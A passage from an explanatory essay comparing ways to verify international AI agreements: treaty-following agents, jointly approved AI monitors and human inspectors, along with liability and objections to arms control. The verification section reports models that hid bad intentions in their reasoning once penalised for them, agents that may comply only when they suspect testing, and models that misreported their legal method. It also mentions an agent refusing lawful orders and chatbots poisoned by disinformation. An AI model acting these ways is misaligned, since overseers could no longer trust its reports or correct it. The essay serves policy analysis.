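Doing this for every action would be slow and expensive. Agents could instead reserve the full procedure for doubtful cases, reuse earlier reasoning or ask a specialised legal agent.

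AI systems were already fairly good at such work in 2025, when organisers of an experiment anonymously entered AI-written arguments in an international law competition for students. Scores ranged from average to nearly perfect, although judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation and clarity. The article nevertheless describes the agents of its time as too brittle for its scheme. Splitting a task among many agents could also defeat the scheme, since each agent might judge its own part lawful even if the combined result was unlawful.

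### Who interprets the treaty

Each agent would interpret the treaty to guide its own conduct, but its reading would not bind anyone else. By default it would follow the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires reading a treaty in good faith and giving its words their ordinary meaning in light of their context and the treaty's purpose. If the purpose of the declaration rule is to reveal large training efforts, the agent should probably add the three runs together.

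Governments may not want such an impartial reader. Their lawyers usually look for a defensible reading that favours their side, and a government would be tempted to train its agents to do the same. An American agent and a Chinese agent could then behave differently while both obeying the treaty as they understood it.

*Treaty-Following AI* therefore also considers a special tribunal, with human members, whose rulings all the agents would follow. The tribunal could decide hypothetical cases in advance, including the three linked runs. The parties could also write a much longer treaty than usual, since agents can easily read thousands of pages, but diplomats would still have to negotiate all of it.

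The default rules tell interpreters to consider how states have applied a treaty in practice. This creates another risk, because a government could fill the internet with false accounts of that practice to influence the other side's agents. The article describes a pro-Russian network that published up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence chatbots. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories at least a third of the time. Restricting agents to an authenticated archive would remove much of this danger, but the parties would need to agree on its contents.

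### Checking the agents, and states that evade the restriction

The article describes verifying that another state's agents follow the treaty as an open problem. It suggests that verifiers could check that the model in use has the same weights as an approved version. They could also measure a data centre's energy use to look for computing that the agents' records do not explain. The agents could also connect regularly to a certified server, which would compare a random sample of their legal decisions with those of an independent AI.

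Reading an agent's reasoning is not enough to verify that it obeys a treaty. When legal scholars asked language models to identify rules of customary international law, the models described the correct method, but further questions revealed that they had run a general search and relied on unsuitable sources. In other experiments, developers penalised models for expressing bad intentions in their reasoning, and the models learned to hide those intentions. An agent might also obey the treaty only when it suspects it is being tested, which is a problem for any inspection of powerful models.

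All these checks require access to the computers that run the agents, including those of armies and intelligence services. Under the scheme, foreign inspectors don't have to read every order, but they still need to know which model receives them. A limited monitor could check this by comparing hashes, without access to any other data.

A state could also run unrestricted agents in a hidden data centre, or have a nominally private company run them. How soon others noticed would depend on which rule the state broke. A state that was owed a regular payment or transfer of technology would quickly see that it had not arrived. Victims of a cyberattack would know about the attack but might be unable to prove who was behind it. If the treaty banned using AI to automate AI research, a violation on a government's internal network could remain secret for much longer. A treaty could hold each state responsible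 for every agent operating from its territory, which would discourage states from using private companies as cover but would not help anyone find a hidden site.

Even perfect agents would control only the tasks that a government delegates to them. If an agent refused to start the third training run, an employee could start it.

### Comparing the three

| | Limited AI monitor | Human inspectors | Treaty-following agents |
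|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Good if only a verdict leaves the site | Poor for whole-lab inspection, better for outside measurements | Good for orders, but checking the agents requires access to sensitive computers |
| Speed | Minutes to hours per case | Hours to days for access, longer to investigate | Immediate refusal |
| Cost | High to develop and test, low per case | Mostly salaries | Extra computing for legal reasoning, plus the cost of checking every system |
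| Resistance to capture | Depends on joint examination of one fixed system | Depends on many people, though each side can use its own | Weak, because the state being restrained runs the agents |

Human inspection is cheap by the standards of the AI industry. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A hundred inspectors paid $3 million each would cost $300 million a year, while replacing insecure AI chips might cost $120 billion. Paying inspectors much less would be a false economy, because someone who had spent two years reading a laboratory's messages would be worth a great deal to its competitors.

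The three methods differ in how quickly a failure can spread. A government that bribes one inspector silences only that person, and colleagues may still notice the violation. A government that finds a blind spot in a frozen monitor can exploit it at every site until the parties approve a repair. If nobody is checking the weights of treaty-following agents, a government can retrain or replace all of them at once. This is a reason to keep people on site even if a monitor does most of the reading.

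### Who answers for a mistake

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out international law's rules on when a state is responsible for someone's conduct. A state is responsible for its officials even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If an American inspector copied a Chinese company's code while on duty, the United States would be responsible. If the inspector worked for an international organisation, the organisation would normally be responsible instead.

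A state's responsibility for its AI agents is less certain, because an official commentary on the rules states that an act of the state must involve "some action or omission by a human ...". *Treaty-Following AI* argues that the people who deploy and instruct an agent supply that human element. The paper would attribute the agent's conduct to the state that runs it, because the agent depends on that state's computers and the state can stop it at any time. It rejects making the agent a legal person, since a government could then blame its agent for a breach. The simplest solution is for the treaty to state that each party is responsible for its agents' conduct.

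An agent can also make the opposite mistake and refuse a lawful order. In a crisis this could be disastrous for its own government, which would have nobody to blame. Governments would therefore want a way to override refusals, but the same override would let them make the agent carry out an unlawful order.

A jointly approved monitor belongs to no single state, so the treaty would have to specify who compensates a company that is falsely accused. The two governments could share the cost, since both approved the version that made the error. Each government is responsible for how it responds to a verdict. Scher and colleagues' draft would let states go as far as military action against a site they credibly believed was developing superintelligence. A government that attacked a site because of a false alarm could hardly blame the monitor.

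### The case against any agreement with China

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject all such schemes. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They expect China to cheat and the United States to comply, because American courts enforce treaties and the Chinese Communist Party is above the law. China is also behind in important areas of AI, so it would gain from an agreement that slowed the United States.

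In a section that they say Claude 4.7 largely wrote and they edited, they argue that AI leaves nothing for verification to inspect. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They do not believe inspections or ceilings can work for computing time, model weights, talent or electricity. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, the machines that make them, cloud access and expertise.

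The legal brief example is a good argument against trying to verify how people use a model, but a much weaker one against limiting large training runs, which need thousands of chips for days or weeks. AI Frontiers does not discuss Dodge and Hochberg, but it proposes looking for hidden projects by tracking chips, as Baker and colleagues also suggest. Inspectors would count advanced chips using the production and sales records of the few companies that make them, then subtract the chips at declared sites.

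Dodge and Hochberg's policy requires much of the same information as verifying an agreement. To keep chips out of China, the US government has to know where they go, including chips already sold and those that Chinese customers rent abroad. If it can track chips well enough to deny them to China, it can probably track them well enough to check a declared total. If it can't, denial will fail too, and Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that some chips get past current controls. An agreement only has to assume that inspectors would probably discover cheating in time, not that China is honest.

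Their historical argument is harder to answer. They note that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to stop it, and no monitor or inspector can give governments that will. Scher and colleagues also list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their agreement. They accept it because they fear extinction more, but a government that doesn't share that fear has little reason to agree.

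Denial also works only for a limited time. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control over key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years, and they think good policy could make it ten. After that, China could increasingly make the chips itself, and the United States would have no way to deny them and no inspectors to see how China used them.
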